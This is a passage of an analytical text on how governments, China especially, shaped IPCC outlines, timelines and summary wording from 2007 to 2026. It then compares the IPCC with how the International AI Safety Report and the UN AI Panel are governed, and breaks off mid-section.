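After Interlaken, governments elected the British energy researcher Jim Skea as chair of the IPCC and began planning the Seventh Assessment. Before any drafting, governments decide on an outline and a timeline. The outline lists the chapters of each underlying report, with bullet points for the authors to cover. The timeline sets when the authors meet, when governments review the drafts and when governments approve the summaries.

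The outline matters because every sentence in a summary needs a basis in the underlying report. If the outline omits a subject, the authors may not assess it, and the draft summary will then have nothing about it for governments to dispute. If the authors cover it anyway, a delegation can argue that governments had excluded it. Saudi Arabia argued this in Incheon about countries' climate plans, but the finding stayed in. A government can also use the outline to get a subject into the report. China failed to add emissions from before 1970 to the 2007 summary because the chapters lacked the data, and an outline that asks for such data prevents this problem.

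The timeline matters because of the global stocktake, in which countries review their collective progress under the Paris Agreement every five years. The review is meant to guide their next climate plans and their decisions on finance. The second stocktake ends at the UN climate summit in late 2028. Negotiators there can cite a report that governments have approved by then, but a report approved in 2029 could not be used in a stocktake until 2033. A government that expects an unwelcome finding therefore has less reason to fight over its wording if the report will miss the 2028 stocktake.

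### Policy prescription in Hangzhou

Experts drafted the three outlines in Kuala Lumpur in December 2024, and governments discussed them in Hangzhou, China, from 24 February 2025. Under the IPCC's rules, governments "agree" an outline rather than approve it line by line. Sweden, Luxembourg and Ukraine asked delegates not to negotiate the text, but delegates negotiated it anyway, and the session ended on 1 March, more than 30 hours late. According to the Earth Negotiations Bulletin, the United States was absent for the first time in the IPCC's history.

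IPCC reports are supposed to be relevant to policy without prescribing it. The draft outline for Working Group III asked the authors to assess how well existing policies had worked and whether national plans were consistent with global goals. Bose's *IPCC* (2025), an article on the outlines, reports that Saudi Arabia objected to the word "evaluate" because it made the IPCC the judge of climate policies. India, China and Egypt agreed that the IPCC should avoid prescribing policy. India found the analysis of policies' past effects too narrow and suggested a more general "assessment of policies". Egypt supported deleting that analysis and wanted the chapter on future emissions to focus on the world as a whole.

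China objected that science is value neutral, and that evaluating individual countries' policies is not science because it rests on value judgements. It considered current policies, national climate plans and long-term targets to be matters for the political level. New Zealand answered that evaluating policies is part of science.

New Zealand was mostly right. Whether a carbon tax has reduced emissions is an empirical question, even if it is hard to answer, and one of the bullet points China helped to remove was about the effects of policies on emissions. China had a better case on national plans, because whether a plan is ambitious enough depends on how much of the global effort that country ought to make.

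China also did not apply its principle consistently. China, India and Saudi Arabia asked for a reference to historical responsibility, which depends on value judgements at least as much as evaluating a policy does. Ireland objected that this went far beyond the IPCC's mandate. Germany called "equity" and "justice" normative and value-laden, and wanted fewer references to them. This surprised India, which considered equity a major gap in earlier assessments. The final outline mentions equity in ten of Working Group III's fifteen chapters.

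The table lists the main Working Group III disputes in which China took a position.

| Subject | What China wanted | Who else wanted this or something similar | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Analysis of the past effects of policies (Chapter 2) | Delete it | Saudi Arabia, Algeria, Egypt | Deleted |
| Emissions from existing and planned infrastructure | Delete it | Saudi Arabia, Kenya, India, Algeria | Deleted |
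| National climate plans and long-term targets (Chapter 3) | Delete them | Saudi Arabia, Russia, Nigeria | Replaced by "current policies and projections" |
| "National and subnational" policies in a chapter title | Refer to "international cooperation" instead | Saudi Arabia, Russia, India | Changed as China wanted |
| Climate litigation | Delete it | Saudi Arabia, Egypt | Deleted |
| The move from unabated fossil fuels to clean energy | Delete it | Saudi Arabia, Algeria | Shortened to "Energy transitions" |
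| A chapter on links between sectors | Delete it | Saudi Arabia | Kept |
| Historical responsibility | Add it | India, Saudi Arabia | Not added |

In the discussion of energy, China reminded delegates that the IPCC was not an intergovernmental panel on fossil fuels. Its argument about infrastructure was weaker because it objected to highlighting only one or two causes of emissions, but then described the fossil fuel emissions caused by colonialism since the industrial revolution as more important.

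These deletions are less final than deletions from a summary. The bullet points are indicative, and a Working Group II co-chair told Saudi Arabia that an outline guides the authors without influencing their findings. The authors can still write about national policies, since one chapter covers "policies and governance" and another covers current policies. But those who do will have to defend that choice when governments approve the summary. Diana Ürge-Vorsatz, an IPCC vice-chair, warned that being unable to discuss policies for individual sectors would be "a major step backwards in our 30-year history".

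Bose expects the approval sessions to be even more difficult than the Hangzhou meeting. This is plausible because governments now know which subjects the others dislike, but they will probably have fewer sentences to argue about on subjects the outline omits.

Developing countries also got wording into the outlines that they could use later. At India's request, the authors are to cover the total carbon budget as well as the remaining one. The 1.5°C report had not assessed the total budget. The same bullet point covers cumulative emissions by region, which is close to what China had asked for in 2014. China got the word "circumstances" added to a phrase about countries' different stages of development. With Ecuador and Brazil, it also got a reference to technology transfer restored in the Working Group II outline.

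### Where China and its allies differed

China did not always side with India and Saudi Arabia. The co-chairs of Working Group I wanted each chapter to include a plain-language overview, which India, Saudi Arabia, Russia and Algeria opposed. China was one of twenty countries that supported the co-chairs and warned against micromanaging the authors, but the Working Group dropped the overviews.

India and Saudi Arabia also objected to singling out tipping points, thresholds beyond which part of the climate system changes abruptly or irreversibly. The Earth Negotiations Bulletin does not record China joining them. The term stayed in the chapter title, placed after "critical thresholds" and defined in a footnote. China may have been more supportive because one of the group's co-chairs, Zhang Xiaoye, is Chinese, but China objected in Paris in 2007 even though Qin Dahe was a co-chair then.

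Several of China's requests in Working Group II concerned borders and domestic affairs. China called "transboundary" water management a sensitive term, perhaps because several large Asian rivers start in China and flow into other countries. India and Saudi Arabia supported China, and the group chose "across scales" instead. The group also deleted a mention of people moving across borders because of climate change, which China had opposed. China questioned a reference to social unrest and conflict because it had no clear definition.

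China questioned whether losses and damages, the harm from climate change that countries suffer despite adapting, needed its own chapter and suggested covering it in other chapters. Palau, supported by Vanuatu, the Maldives and others, insisted on a separate chapter, and it stayed. Palau's delegate later complained that "larger developing countries" were at odds with small islands and the poorest countries.

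### The case for each timeline

Governments agreed on the timelines of the Fifth and Sixth Assessments with little difficulty. They failed to agree on one for the Seventh in January and July 2024, and again in Hangzhou. There, more than twenty delegations supported the co-chairs' plan to finish all three Working Group reports in time for the stocktake. India, supported by Saudi Arabia and South Africa, proposed July 2028 for Working Group I, December 2028 for Working Group II and April 2029 for Working Group III. China only asked how the IPCC would align its work with future stocktakes. That was a fair question, because stocktakes take place every five years and an assessment takes about six and a half, so the two cannot match every time.

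The Panel let the Working Groups recruit authors and postponed the decision to its next session, in Lima from 27 to 30 October 2025. *Summary of the 63rd Session of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change* (Templeton, Botchwey and Davenport, 2025) describes the arguments in detail. The co-chairs planned for governments to approve the three summaries in May, June and July 2028. After complaints about the pace, they offered longer review periods and two months between approval sessions.

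Supporters of a later date were mainly concerned about the workload of government reviewers. The drafts of the three reports would arrive one after another and partly overlap, and a ministry with few specialists would have to comment on all of them. Kenya called a realistic timeline "a great equalizer". A later date would also give scientists in developing countries more time to publish research for the authors to assess. India added that the stocktake was external to the IPCC and that no rule required the reports to be ready for it.

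The other side argued that a longer timeline would exclude people too. The authors are volunteers, and a longer cycle would require a bigger commitment from them. Sweden pointed out that authors would also have more literature to read. Antigua and Barbuda said that the proposed cycle was about as long as the previous two. Australia argued that countries with little climate science of their own rely on IPCC reports to take part in international meetings.

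The concern for reviewers is real, but it does not clearly justify a delay. Many of the smallest governments, including Nauru, Palau, Vanuatu, and São Tomé and Príncipe, accepted the co-chairs' revised plan. São Tomé and Príncipe said a longer cycle would strain its government more. Other poor countries, such as Burundi and Zimbabwe, wanted more time, so one cannot dismiss the concern as an excuse made by large emitters. Governments could also help reviewers directly, for example through the training South Korea suggested. More time would help some authors publish but make it harder for others to stay involved. Templeton and colleagues record no figures from either camp on which effect is larger.

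Speaking in its own name, China said that authors needed more time, that coordinating its government's reviews was a significant challenge, and that the revised timeline could put pressure on developing countries. It called the plan unsatisfactory and wanted the cycle to continue into the second half of 2029. That request was less specific than India's proposal, because the Synthesis Report was already due by late 2029. Templeton and colleagues do not record China calling the stocktake irrelevant to the IPCC, as India did, or suggesting that governments postpone it, as Russia did.

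The Panel could agree only to let work continue in 2026. Skea had called planning year by year the "worst option" in everyone's opinion.

### Three attempts in 2026

The next session met in Bangkok from 24 to 27 March 2026. Skea had left the timeline off the provisional agenda because he saw no sign that governments would compromise. According to the Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *64th Session of the IPCC (IPCC-64)* (2026), China, India, Saudi Arabia, Russia, South Africa, Egypt, Algeria, Venezuela and Kenya asked to discuss it. Many supporters of the earlier date preferred informal consultations. The countries that wanted later reports were therefore not simply avoiding the subject, although their request did not commit them to a compromise.

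Delegates added the item but postponed the decision to October. Saudi Arabia had warned that this could leave the IPCC without an approved budget. The IPCC was already short of money because it was spending more than governments contributed and, as Table.Media's *IPCC* (2026) reports, the United States had withdrawn.

Governments met again in Addis Ababa from 12 to 16 October. Bomzan (2026), in *Suspended 65th session of the IPCC to resume in December*, lists the four options that remained by the end, with these dates for the Working Group reports:

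| Option | Working Group I | Working Group II | Working Group III |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | May 2028 | July 2028 | September 2028 |
| 2 | May 2028 | September 2028 | February 2029 |
| 3 | May 2028 | April 2029 | July 2029 |
| 4 | April 2028 | July 2028 | October 2028 |

Under all four options, the physical science report would be ready by May 2028. The dispute is about the reports on impacts and on cutting emissions, which bear more directly on what governments should do and who should pay. The positions had also moved further apart, since the third option schedules these two reports three to four months later than India proposed in Hangzhou.

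According to Bomzan, who is sympathetic to the longer timeline, the technical phase of the stocktake ends in June 2028. Under every option, only the Working Group I report would be ready by then. This weakens the case for hurrying, but governments could still use the other two reports when they conclude the stocktake at the summit later that year.

Skea suspended the session on Friday evening with no agreement on the timeline or the budget. Carbon Brief's *Q&A* (2026) names India, Kenya, Russia and Saudi Arabia among the loudest supporters of later dates. China is not on that list, but *IPCC breaks budget deadlock, but impasse over its report timeline continues* (Basu, 2026) includes it among the countries that resisted the 2028 schedule. China was therefore one of the opponents, but neither account shows it leading them.

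The session resumed online on 1 December. Early on 4 December, governments agreed on a budget for 2027 and postponed talks on the timeline until their next meeting, in Singapore in March 2027. The IPCC announced that work on all the planned reports could continue. Carbon Brief's *IPCC 'agrees' 2027 budget, but defers AR7 timeline talks* (2026) quotes Robert Vautard, the other co-chair of Working Group I, as calling the announcement "optimistic" and even "misleading", because the work would continue "under very difficult conditions". Carbon Brief had also heard that the decision allows work to continue only until the Singapore meeting and leaves later milestones undecided.

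In April, Skea had said that the reports could come out by the end of 2028 only if governments agreed on a timeline before the end of 2026. If he was right, the countries that wanted later dates will get them without persuading anyone, because failing to agree also delays the reports. The Working Group I report may still be ready in time, since neither camp's options in Addis Ababa put it later than May 2028.

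## What approval changed, and how much of it was China's doing

The table lists the main requests China made or supported between 2007 and 2026. "Kept" means the draft text survived, and a dash means the public record gives no position.

| Session | What China wanted | Allies | Opponents | Authors | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paris 2007 | Weaken "very likely" for the human cause of warming | Saudi Arabia | 14 countries | Against | Kept, with a footnote |
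| Paris 2007 | Delete the comparison with the Sun | Saudi Arabia | UK, France, Germany, US, others | Defended the figure | Deleted |
| Paris 2007 | Delete a sentence on Greenland's past climate | Saudi Arabia, Bahamas | – | – | Kept; objection withdrawn |
| Brussels 2007 | Lower "very high confidence" in observed impacts | Saudi Arabia | France, UK, US, Germany, others | Against, with a protest | Confidence level deleted |
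| Brussels 2007 | Delete a paragraph on emissions cuts | Brazil, Saudi Arabia | Germany | – | Deleted |
| Bangkok 2007 | Lower "much evidence" for a cost estimate | – | Germany, US, five others | Defended the estimate | Softened |
| Bangkok 2007 | Add emissions from before 1970 | Brazil, Cuba, UK | US, Canada | – | Not added |
| Stockholm 2013 | Remove the carbon budget | – | – | Against | Kept |
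| Stockholm 2013 | Replace "approximately linear" | Saudi Arabia | UK, Ireland | Defended the finding | Kept |
| Berlin 2014 | Remove the income groups | India, Brazil, Saudi Arabia, many others | EU, US, Japan, others | Defended the groups | Deleted |
| Berlin 2014 | Question "more than half" of emissions since 1970 | – | – | Defended it, then revised it | Softened |
| Berlin 2014 | Restore a comparison of emissions from infrastructure | Saudi Arabia | US, UK, Netherlands | – | Not added |
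| Incheon 2018 | Stress equity, finance and technology | Egypt, Maldives, Pakistan | US | – | Added in part |
| Online 2022 | Keep "developed" and "developing" on a chart | Bolivia, Ecuador | US; 13 countries backed regional labels | Offered regional labels | Chart withdrawn |
| Online 2022 | Say climate action "can help" development | India, South Africa, Saudi Arabia | 13 countries | Offered a compromise | Softened |
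| Online 2022 | Raise confidence in a finding on technology transfer | – | – | Agreed | Raised, for a weaker claim |
| Interlaken 2023 | Keep out a figure on the causes of warming | India, Saudi Arabia | France and 15 others | Many wanted it | Left out |
| Interlaken 2023 | Move the 2035 emissions cuts out of the text | Tanzania, India, Saudi Arabia | – | Agreed | Moved to a table |
| Interlaken 2023 | Add "historical responsibilities" | Bolivia | – | Against | Not added |
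| Interlaken 2023 | Add a sentence on barriers to technology transfer | – | US | Thought it redundant | Not added |
| Hangzhou 2025 | Delete the past effects of policies from an outline | Saudi Arabia, Algeria, Egypt | New Zealand | Not yet appointed | Deleted |
| 2025–2026 | Later dates for the next reports | India, Saudi Arabia, Kenya, others | More than 20 delegations | Co-chairs proposed 2028 | Undecided |

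Ten of China's fourteen requests to delete, weaken or keep out text succeeded at least in part, compared with two of its six requests to add or strengthen text. The other two rows concern a chart's labels and the timeline.

These numbers do not measure China's success rate, because published disputes are a biased sample. The Earth Negotiations Bulletin reports what its writers find notable, and journalists then pick the worst quarrels. Nobody notices when authors accept a change after a written comment, or leave a sentence out of the draft because they expect trouble. The table also omits most of China's small corrections, which were often reasonable and often succeeded. It therefore makes China look more combative than it was and may miss some of China's most effective influence.

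### What the successful requests share

Delegates succeeded in removing text that the summary could do without. It still made sense without the solar comparison or a confidence level, but it would not have made sense without a statement on whether humans cause warming. This explanation is partly hindsight, because once delegates delete a sentence, we know the summary can do without it. But it also fits the failed removals, since the carbon budget was one of the main results of the 2013 report and was based on the linear relationship.

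Additions needed support in the underlying report. In Incheon, China's allies could point to the chapters' passages on equity, but in Bangkok the chapters had no emissions data from before 1970. Such support was not always enough, because any country could block an addition it disliked.

Deadline pressure explains some of the results. Delegates deleted the solar comparison, the confidence level and the income groups on the last scheduled evening or later. But chairs postpone the hardest text, so these disputes would probably have reached the final night anyway. Delegates kept "very likely" on the same day they deleted the solar comparison, and that night China gave way on Greenland. In Interlaken, the late hour protected the authors' text because so many delegates had left. A deadline seems to help a country only if that country would be satisfied with a deletion and the others can publish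 without the sentence.

China also did not need several allies. Only Saudi Arabia supported it in the Brussels dispute over "very high confidence", and no support is recorded for it in Bangkok, where it got "much evidence" lowered. A request for earlier emissions data failed even though Brazil, Cuba and the UK all wanted the data. The number of allies matters more for the footnote rule, which works badly against a large group. The big coalition in Berlin removed far more text than China's small ones had.

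Disputes were likely over subjects under negotiation in the UNFCCC, but that is a poor guide to who won them, because a subject that matters to China in the treaty talks usually matters to the United States too. *A multistage crucible of revision and approval shapes IPCC policymaker summaries* (Mach, Freeman and colleagues, 2016) compares two summaries of the Fifth Assessment. Each had a box on Article 2 of the UNFCCC, which sets out the treaty's objective. Governments approved the box in Working Group II's summary after long discussions, and it grew from 445 to 593 words. They deleted the one in the Synthesis Report. The treaty and the year were the same, so the difference must have come from the wording or from how the sessions went.

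### How much the summaries changed

Mach and colleagues compared the draft that governments reviewed with the final text for all eight summaries of the Fourth and Fifth Assessments. Every summary grew, by 17 to 53 percent, counting only words outside figures and tables. *Government Influence in Information Production in International Organizations* (Bayer and Crippa, 2025) reports that the 2022 mitigation summary also grew, by 28 percent, from 17,359 to 22,212 words.

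Politically sensitive passages often grew the most. In Stockholm, the findings on cumulative emissions, which included the carbon budget China had wanted to remove, grew from 145 to 275 words. Text shrank when governments could not agree. The Berlin section on international cooperation fell from 677 words to 233, a cut of 66 percent, somewhat less than the "almost 75 percent" Stavins complained about.

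Mach and colleagues also divided the number of words deleted from each summary by the number added. The ratio was highest for Brussels (0.47) and Berlin (0.33), the sessions with the worst quarrels over deletions. It was lowest for Paris in 2007 (0.07), even though delegates there had deleted the solar comparison. The method is good at detecting sessions that went badly, but it cannot detect a small deletion that matters, because removing one sentence, or the three words "very high confidence", hardly changes the ratio.

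Mach and colleagues also classified all 886 revisions to Working Group II's 2014 summary, assigning each up to two purposes. The summary's authors made 598 revisions before the session, in response to written comments, and the other 288 were made during it. In the session, the most common purposes were policy relevance and more comprehensive examples, at 15 percent each, followed by explanation and clarity. Changes to how strongly a statement was qualified, the category closest to China's 2007 disputes, made up only 6 percent.

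The summary was a mild case, with a deletion ratio of 0.12, so approval may look more harmless here than it would in other cases. The researchers were also judging their own work, since one of them, Chris Field, had co-chaired Working Group II. Knowing the text helped them understand why each change was made, but it may also have made them generous. They did not code which country requested each change, so the study cannot show how many of the changes were China's.

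### Counting interventions

Hughes counted how often the Bulletin mentions each government in its reports on the three Working Group sessions of the Sixth Assessment. The EU and its member states account for 24 percent of the mentions, India for 15, Saudi Arabia for 11 and the United States for 9. China comes eighth, with about 3 percent. Saint Lucia, Saint Kitts and Nevis, and Trinidad and Tobago together have 165 mentions, or 6 percent, so the total is around 2,750 and China has about 80.

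The true number is certainly higher. Bayer, Crippa and colleagues (2023), in *Government Participation in Virtual Negotiations*, note that the Bulletin is not a transcript and that its writers tend not to list every country that seconds another. The three sessions also took place online, mostly during European office hours. Larger delegations generally spoke more, but this relationship disappeared for countries in distant time zones, including those in East Asia, so China might have spoken more in person.

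Even a perfect count would not measure influence, because it would give a minor suggestion the same weight as an objection that blocks a chart, and a failed request the same weight as a successful one. Under consensus, a country can have a large effect with a few objections if it persists. Some delegates are also more influential than others. Hughes cites David Warrilow, who attended for Britain from 1995 to 2016. Other delegates sought his opinion, and the chairs often asked him to run contact groups. The Bulletin does not attribute statements made in those groups to countries.

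Without China's objection in Brussels, Saudi Arabia would have been alone in opposing "very high confidence", and the other governments could have threatened it with a footnote, as they did in Madrid. China's objection was therefore probably decisive there, and probably decisive on the solar comparison too. In Bangkok, no other country is on record as questioning the "much evidence" grade. In Berlin, more than a dozen other governments opposed the income groups and would almost certainly have blocked them without China. China's effect on the 2022 investment chart is harder to judge. Without China, Bolivia and Ecuador would have struggled to hold out against thirteen countries, but the chart would also have survived if the United States had accepted the original labels.

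China was most clearly responsible for a few changes in 2007. It shared most of its later successes with others, and some would have happened anyway.

### Why China objected

Treaty interests are the most obvious explanation. They account for China's focus on past emissions, its dislike of charts that separate it from poorer countries, and its insistence on finance and technology. Bayer and Crippa find the same pattern among governments in general. They analysed 4,347 written comments from 42 governments on the draft of the 2022 mitigation summary, which they divided into 40 parts. Countries with more oil wealth per person submitted more comments. Countries with large industrial sectors were more likely to comment on the parts about carbon capture, and those with large farm sectors on the parts about land use. The study measures governments' attempts to change the summary, not whether they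 succeeded, and it does not single out China.

China's interests do not explain why it asked for a more exact term than "pre-industrial", or why it supported plain-language overviews in Hangzhou. They only partly explain the Berlin deletions, because one of the deleted comparisons would have attributed some of China's emissions to the countries that bought its goods. The explanation is also hard to refute, since almost any request can be linked to some interest after the fact.

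Scientific disagreement explains some requests better. Scientists understood the Sun's past output poorly, and "more than 90%" was apparently slightly wrong. But if China were motivated mainly by doubt about the evidence, it would probably have asked at times for more certainty in a finding that was inconvenient for it. In the only recorded case where China got a confidence level raised, the finding was about technology transfer, which China wanted. There is also no obvious scientific reason for removing references to the chapters.

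China usually presents itself as defending developing countries, and in Incheon and Interlaken it argued for things many of them wanted. Solidarity explains its positions less well when developing countries disagree. In Hangzhou, China questioned the separate chapter on losses and damages that Palau and Vanuatu wanted. In 2022 it rejected regional labels that Mexico and Chile supported. The two-group division it defended also hides the poorest countries' low emissions, as the authors pointed out in Berlin.

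China disputed the human cause of warming in 2007 but not in 2013. The simpler explanation for the change is that the science had become more certain. China's own experts could also have influenced it, since Hughes argues that a government with many authors, or with a co-chair, may find it harder to diverge from science that its own experts wrote. But Qin Dahe was co-chair in both years. He led the delegation that disputed the finding in 2007, and China still asked for the removal of the carbon budget in 2013.

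Having authors who work in its country may even help a government get what it wants. Crippa and Bayer (2026), in *The Politics of National Ties in International Organization Reports*, examined which government comments on the 2022 mitigation summary its authors accepted. A comment was more likely to succeed if the relevant section's authors worked in the country that submitted it. Crippa and Bayer do not think governments pressured the authors, because authors employed by governments showed no such favouritism. They suggest the explanation is career incentives, such as appointments and research funding.

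The evidence for that mechanism is weaker than the evidence for the pattern. In a survey of 225 IPCC authors, Crippa and Bayer randomly varied which government had supposedly made a comment, and this had no effect on whether authors would accept it. They attribute this to the artificial setting, in which authors decided alone and could not appeal to the underlying report. The pattern could also arise because governments ask their own scientists for help with the comments, as China did in 2007, and authors from the same country find the resulting arguments familiar and convincing. Under either explanation, a government that gets its changes into the draft has less to ask for in the plenary, so China would look restrained there if Chinese authors had accommodated its comments.

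Treaty interests still explain the most about China's objections, particularly since 2013. They probably determine which sentences China contests, but the IPCC's rules require it to give scientific or procedural reasons. Those reasons can be good, as they were about the income groups, even if they aren't the motive.

### The case against approval

Critics argue that approval weakens the findings. De Pryck describes the concern that governments add caveats and vague terms until a statement means very little, and quotes a description of the results as "least-common denominator generalities". Inside Climate News' *Corporate Interests ‘Watered Down’ the Latest IPCC Climate Report, Investigations Find* goes further, reporting that delegates in 2023 made changes that "directly contradict scientific evidence". If so, the IPCC authors failed at their main task, which is to reject such changes. The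 episodes in the table don't support this charge, because they show text that became vaguer or disappeared but no approved sentence that the authors considered false.

Some evidence also counts against a general weakening. Galiani, Mettola La Giglia and Sosa (2026), in *Divergence in Climate Change Communication*, used language models to score about 114,000 matched pairs of claims from all six assessments and ten American and British news outlets. They found that the wording shifts towards the more severe end of the source, both within the IPCC's reports and in the press, mainly because writers emphasize the larger effects within a range. The wording still stays inside the accepted scientific ranges.

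This is hard to reconcile with the idea that governments steadily water down the science. But authors choose what to emphasize before governments see the draft, so they could have caused the shift, and approval could still have reduced it. A study of matched claims also cannot include a claim that governments removed, because there is nothing left to match it with. It therefore provides little evidence about Berlin, where the problem was missing content.

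De Pryck distinguishes consensus that narrows the text to conclusions everybody accepts from consensus that makes room for everybody's concerns. This helps explain why summaries both grow and lose text. A summary gets longer when each government can add its own example or qualification. But a chart can have only one set of country groups, and if governments cannot agree on the groups, they can only agree to delete the chart. More diplomacy would not necessarily have saved the charts in Berlin, though showing two groupings might have.

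### The case for approval

Approval seems to make some summaries clearer, though less often than its defenders suggest. According to Scientific American's *Spot the Differences in New IPCC Report*, Thomas Stocker, the co-chair in Stockholm, said the changes there were mostly meant to express the science more clearly, and that the draft's key messages and charts had all survived. In Inside Climate News' *Do IPCC Reports Communicate Effectively?*, Field calls the approval process "a little jewel" because scientists can test their explanations on governments.

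Mach and colleagues found that half of the eight summaries became easier to read during approval, according to a standard formula based on word and sentence length. Most also became more cohesive, meaning they connected their ideas more explicitly, which helps non-expert readers. These gains are modest, and professional editors could probably achieve them too. But delegates can also tell the authors which findings a ministry would misunderstand, which editors could not do.

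Defenders also point out that the underlying report remains available, so anyone can look up the solar comparison or the income groups. The IPCC (2021) requires any later substantive changes to the report to be identified in writing. But Hughes notes that authors expect only reviewers, colleagues and students to read a whole chapter. De Pryck mentions proposals to make the chapters and Technical Summaries more prominent, which would reduce this problem without changing the approval process.

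The best argument for approval is that it commits governments to the findings. Outsiders can use that commitment too. De Pryck reports that civil society groups have used the summaries as evidence in climate lawsuits. The commitment has limits, as the American disclaimer of 2018 showed, and does not oblige a government to cut emissions.

Governments' commitment to a summary is only as valuable as the text they approve. They have accepted increasingly firm statements that humans cause warming, and China's attempt to weaken one of them failed, so approval gained their commitment without weakening the science much. But the summaries they approve often leave out which countries' emissions are growing and who should pay.

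## 2023–2026: AI risk assessments written without government approval

Governments have not approved the wording of either of the two main international assessments of AI. One is the International AI Safety Report, which grew out of a November 2023 summit at Bletchley Park in England. The other comes from the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (UN AI Panel), which the UN General Assembly set up in August 2025. Both are scientist-only assessments, meaning that the authors decide the final text, even if governments helped choose them or commented on drafts. Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist and Turing Award winner, chairs the report and co-chairs the panel.

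### Who decides the text of the International AI Safety Report

The report began at Bletchley, where the United Kingdom commissioned a review of the science on the risks of advanced AI with the support of 28 countries and the European Union, according to *The Future of International Scientific Assessments of AI's Risks* (2024), a Carnegie Endowment for International Peace paper by Pouget, Dennis and colleagues. Governments set the subject through this request, and the UK chose Bengio as chair. After that, governments had much less control than they have at the IPCC.

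The UK government's *International Scientific Report on Advanced AI Safety* (2024) sets out the rules for the first edition. The chair decides the scope, appoints the writers and has the final say on the content, "including wording in the final version". Each country that attended the summit can nominate one person to an Expert Advisory Panel, which also has a nominee from the UN. The nominees meet at least twice and comment on drafts. They later see a nearly finished version, and anyone who still disagrees can have the disagreement noted in a footnote or an appendix. The chair has to seek consensus among the nominees but decides alone if they don't reach it.

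The UK government said these principles were inspired by the practice of bodies like the IPCC, and the footnote option resembles the IPCC's but works differently. At the IPCC, the threat of a footnote can persuade a government to agree, because the footnote would show who blocked agreement. The chair of the AI report doesn't need anyone's agreement, so a nominee risks little by adding a footnote, and the text stays the same. Pouget and colleagues mention a footnote in the interim report of May 2024, in which Ireland's nominee "noted concern that the general tone of the report is excessively negative". At an IPCC session, a delegation with this complaint could have contested sentence after sentence until the tone changed or time ran out.

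Not all the nominees are scientists. In July 2025, the UK government's *International AI Safety Report* page listed 28 national nominees, roughly half of whom worked for ministries or public agencies, including France's national coordinator for AI and a lawyer from the US Department of Commerce. Their comments could therefore reflect a government's position as easily as their own expertise. China's nominee was Yi Zeng, a professor at the Chinese Academy of Sciences. The rules do not require the secretariat to publish the nominees' comments, so outsiders may learn less about the changes nominees asked for than about those requested in the written comments the IPCC publishes.

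The UK has more influence than the other governments because it hosts the secretariat, which advises the chair on whom to appoint, collects the nominees' comments and coordinates the edits. Pouget and colleagues also point out that the UK set the procedures unilaterally, although the UK government (2025) later described them as agreed by the chair and the advisory panel. The UK is to keep the secretariat until the participating countries agree on a permanent international home. Pouget and colleagues do not accuse the UK of changing any findings, and praise the interim report as sober.

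The first full edition came out in January 2025. In October, *International AI Safety Report 2025* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025) updated that edition's account of what AI can do, and in November Bengio and colleagues published another update, on safeguards. The second edition followed in February 2026. According to Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), outside specialists reviewed early drafts by its team of more than 30 writers. A combined draft then went to the advisory panel of governments' nominees, a group of senior researchers, and representatives of civil society and industry, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. The governments' nominees therefore commented at the same stage as the companies whose products the report assesses. The writers incorporated feedback "where appropriate".

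The second edition also covers less than the first, because the team dropped bias, privacy, copyright and environmental effects to concentrate on risks from the most advanced systems. At the IPCC, governments would have had to agree to such a change when they negotiated the outline. The AI report's team did not need that agreement, but the report has no government's endorsement, and its disclaimer states that it does not necessarily represent the views of the governments that supported it. The list of nominating countries in the 2026 edition includes China but no longer the United States.

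### What resolution 79/325 lets governments do

The UN General Assembly created the UN AI Panel by consensus in resolution 79/325, *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025). The panel is to publish one summary report a year on the opportunities, risks and impacts of AI, along with shorter thematic briefs "as it deems necessary". The report has to be "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive", much like IPCC reports.

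The resolution limits the panel to the non-military domain. This may be the largest omission that governments have imposed on an AI assessment, and they imposed it before the panel had any members. The exclusion is part of the panel's mandate, so it is more final than the removal of a subject from an IPCC outline, which authors can sometimes work around.

Governments also appoint the members. The UN Secretary-General issues an open call and recommends 40 people, and the General Assembly appoints them for three years. The criteria are expertise, a range of disciplines, and regional and gender balance, with "due consideration" for government nominees. No more than two members may have the same nationality or affiliation, and UN employees cannot serve. More than 2,600 people from over 140 countries applied, according to the United Nations' *FAQ* on the panel. The Assembly approved the 40 in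 February 2026 by 117 votes to 2, with China in favour and the United States and Paraguay against (Desmarais, 2026).

The 40 members come from 37 countries. China, the United States and Germany have two each, and the Chinese members are Haitao Song and Jian Wang. All members serve in a personal capacity and must disclose financial, professional and personal interests that could affect their impartiality. The resolution does not bar government officials or company employees. In *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*, Oweke counts four members whose main job is at a large American technology company. Oweke represented 134 developing countries in UN negotiations on AI and is now at the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank.

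The resolution includes no step for governments to approve the text or comment on a draft. They receive the annual report at a yearly conference, the Global Dialogue on AI Governance. The co-chairs brief the General Assembly and hear its views up to twice a year. The FAQ says that the panel's findings are "not subject to UN review or approval", and that the secretariat, which a UN office coordinates, does not direct the scientific work.

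| Step | IPCC summary | International AI Safety Report | UN AI Panel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scope | Governments agree the outline | Governments set the subject, the chair decides the scope | Governments set the mandate, the panel picks topics within it |
| People | Governments elect the co-chairs | The chair appoints the writers, governments nominate advisers | The General Assembly appoints all 40 members |
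| Drafts | Governments comment in writing | Nominees comment | No formal role for governments |
| Final wording | Governments approve each line, with authors present | The chair and writers decide | The members decide |
| Disagreement | Footnote or session report | Footnote or appendix for nominees | No procedure for governments |

Governments therefore have more say over who writes the UN AI Panel's reports than over who writes the International AI Safety Report, but less opportunity to comment on the Panel's drafts.

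Governments can still put pressure on the UN AI Panel in other ways. The panel depends partly on voluntary contributions, and Bengio asked the General Assembly in June 2026 to keep funding in-person meetings. When the Assembly reviews UN digital policy in 2027, it can also decide whether the panel continues. A government that dislikes a finding cannot change its wording. It can give less money or argue for a different mandate, but these are less precise than objecting to a single word.

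Oweke also notes that a plenary of governments sets the IPCC's rules for preparing reports and handling conflicts of interest, whereas the UN AI Panel's leadership has to write its own because the General Assembly could not agree on detailed rules. Developing countries had wanted governments to have some say in how the panel runs, but richer countries refused.

### Forty authors and a deadline

The panel first met on 3 March 2026 and had to present something at the Global Dialogue in July. On 19 June, the co-chairs explained to the General Assembly how the members had worked, as recorded in an automatic transcript, UN Transcripts' *Informal meeting of the plenary to hear a briefing* (2026).

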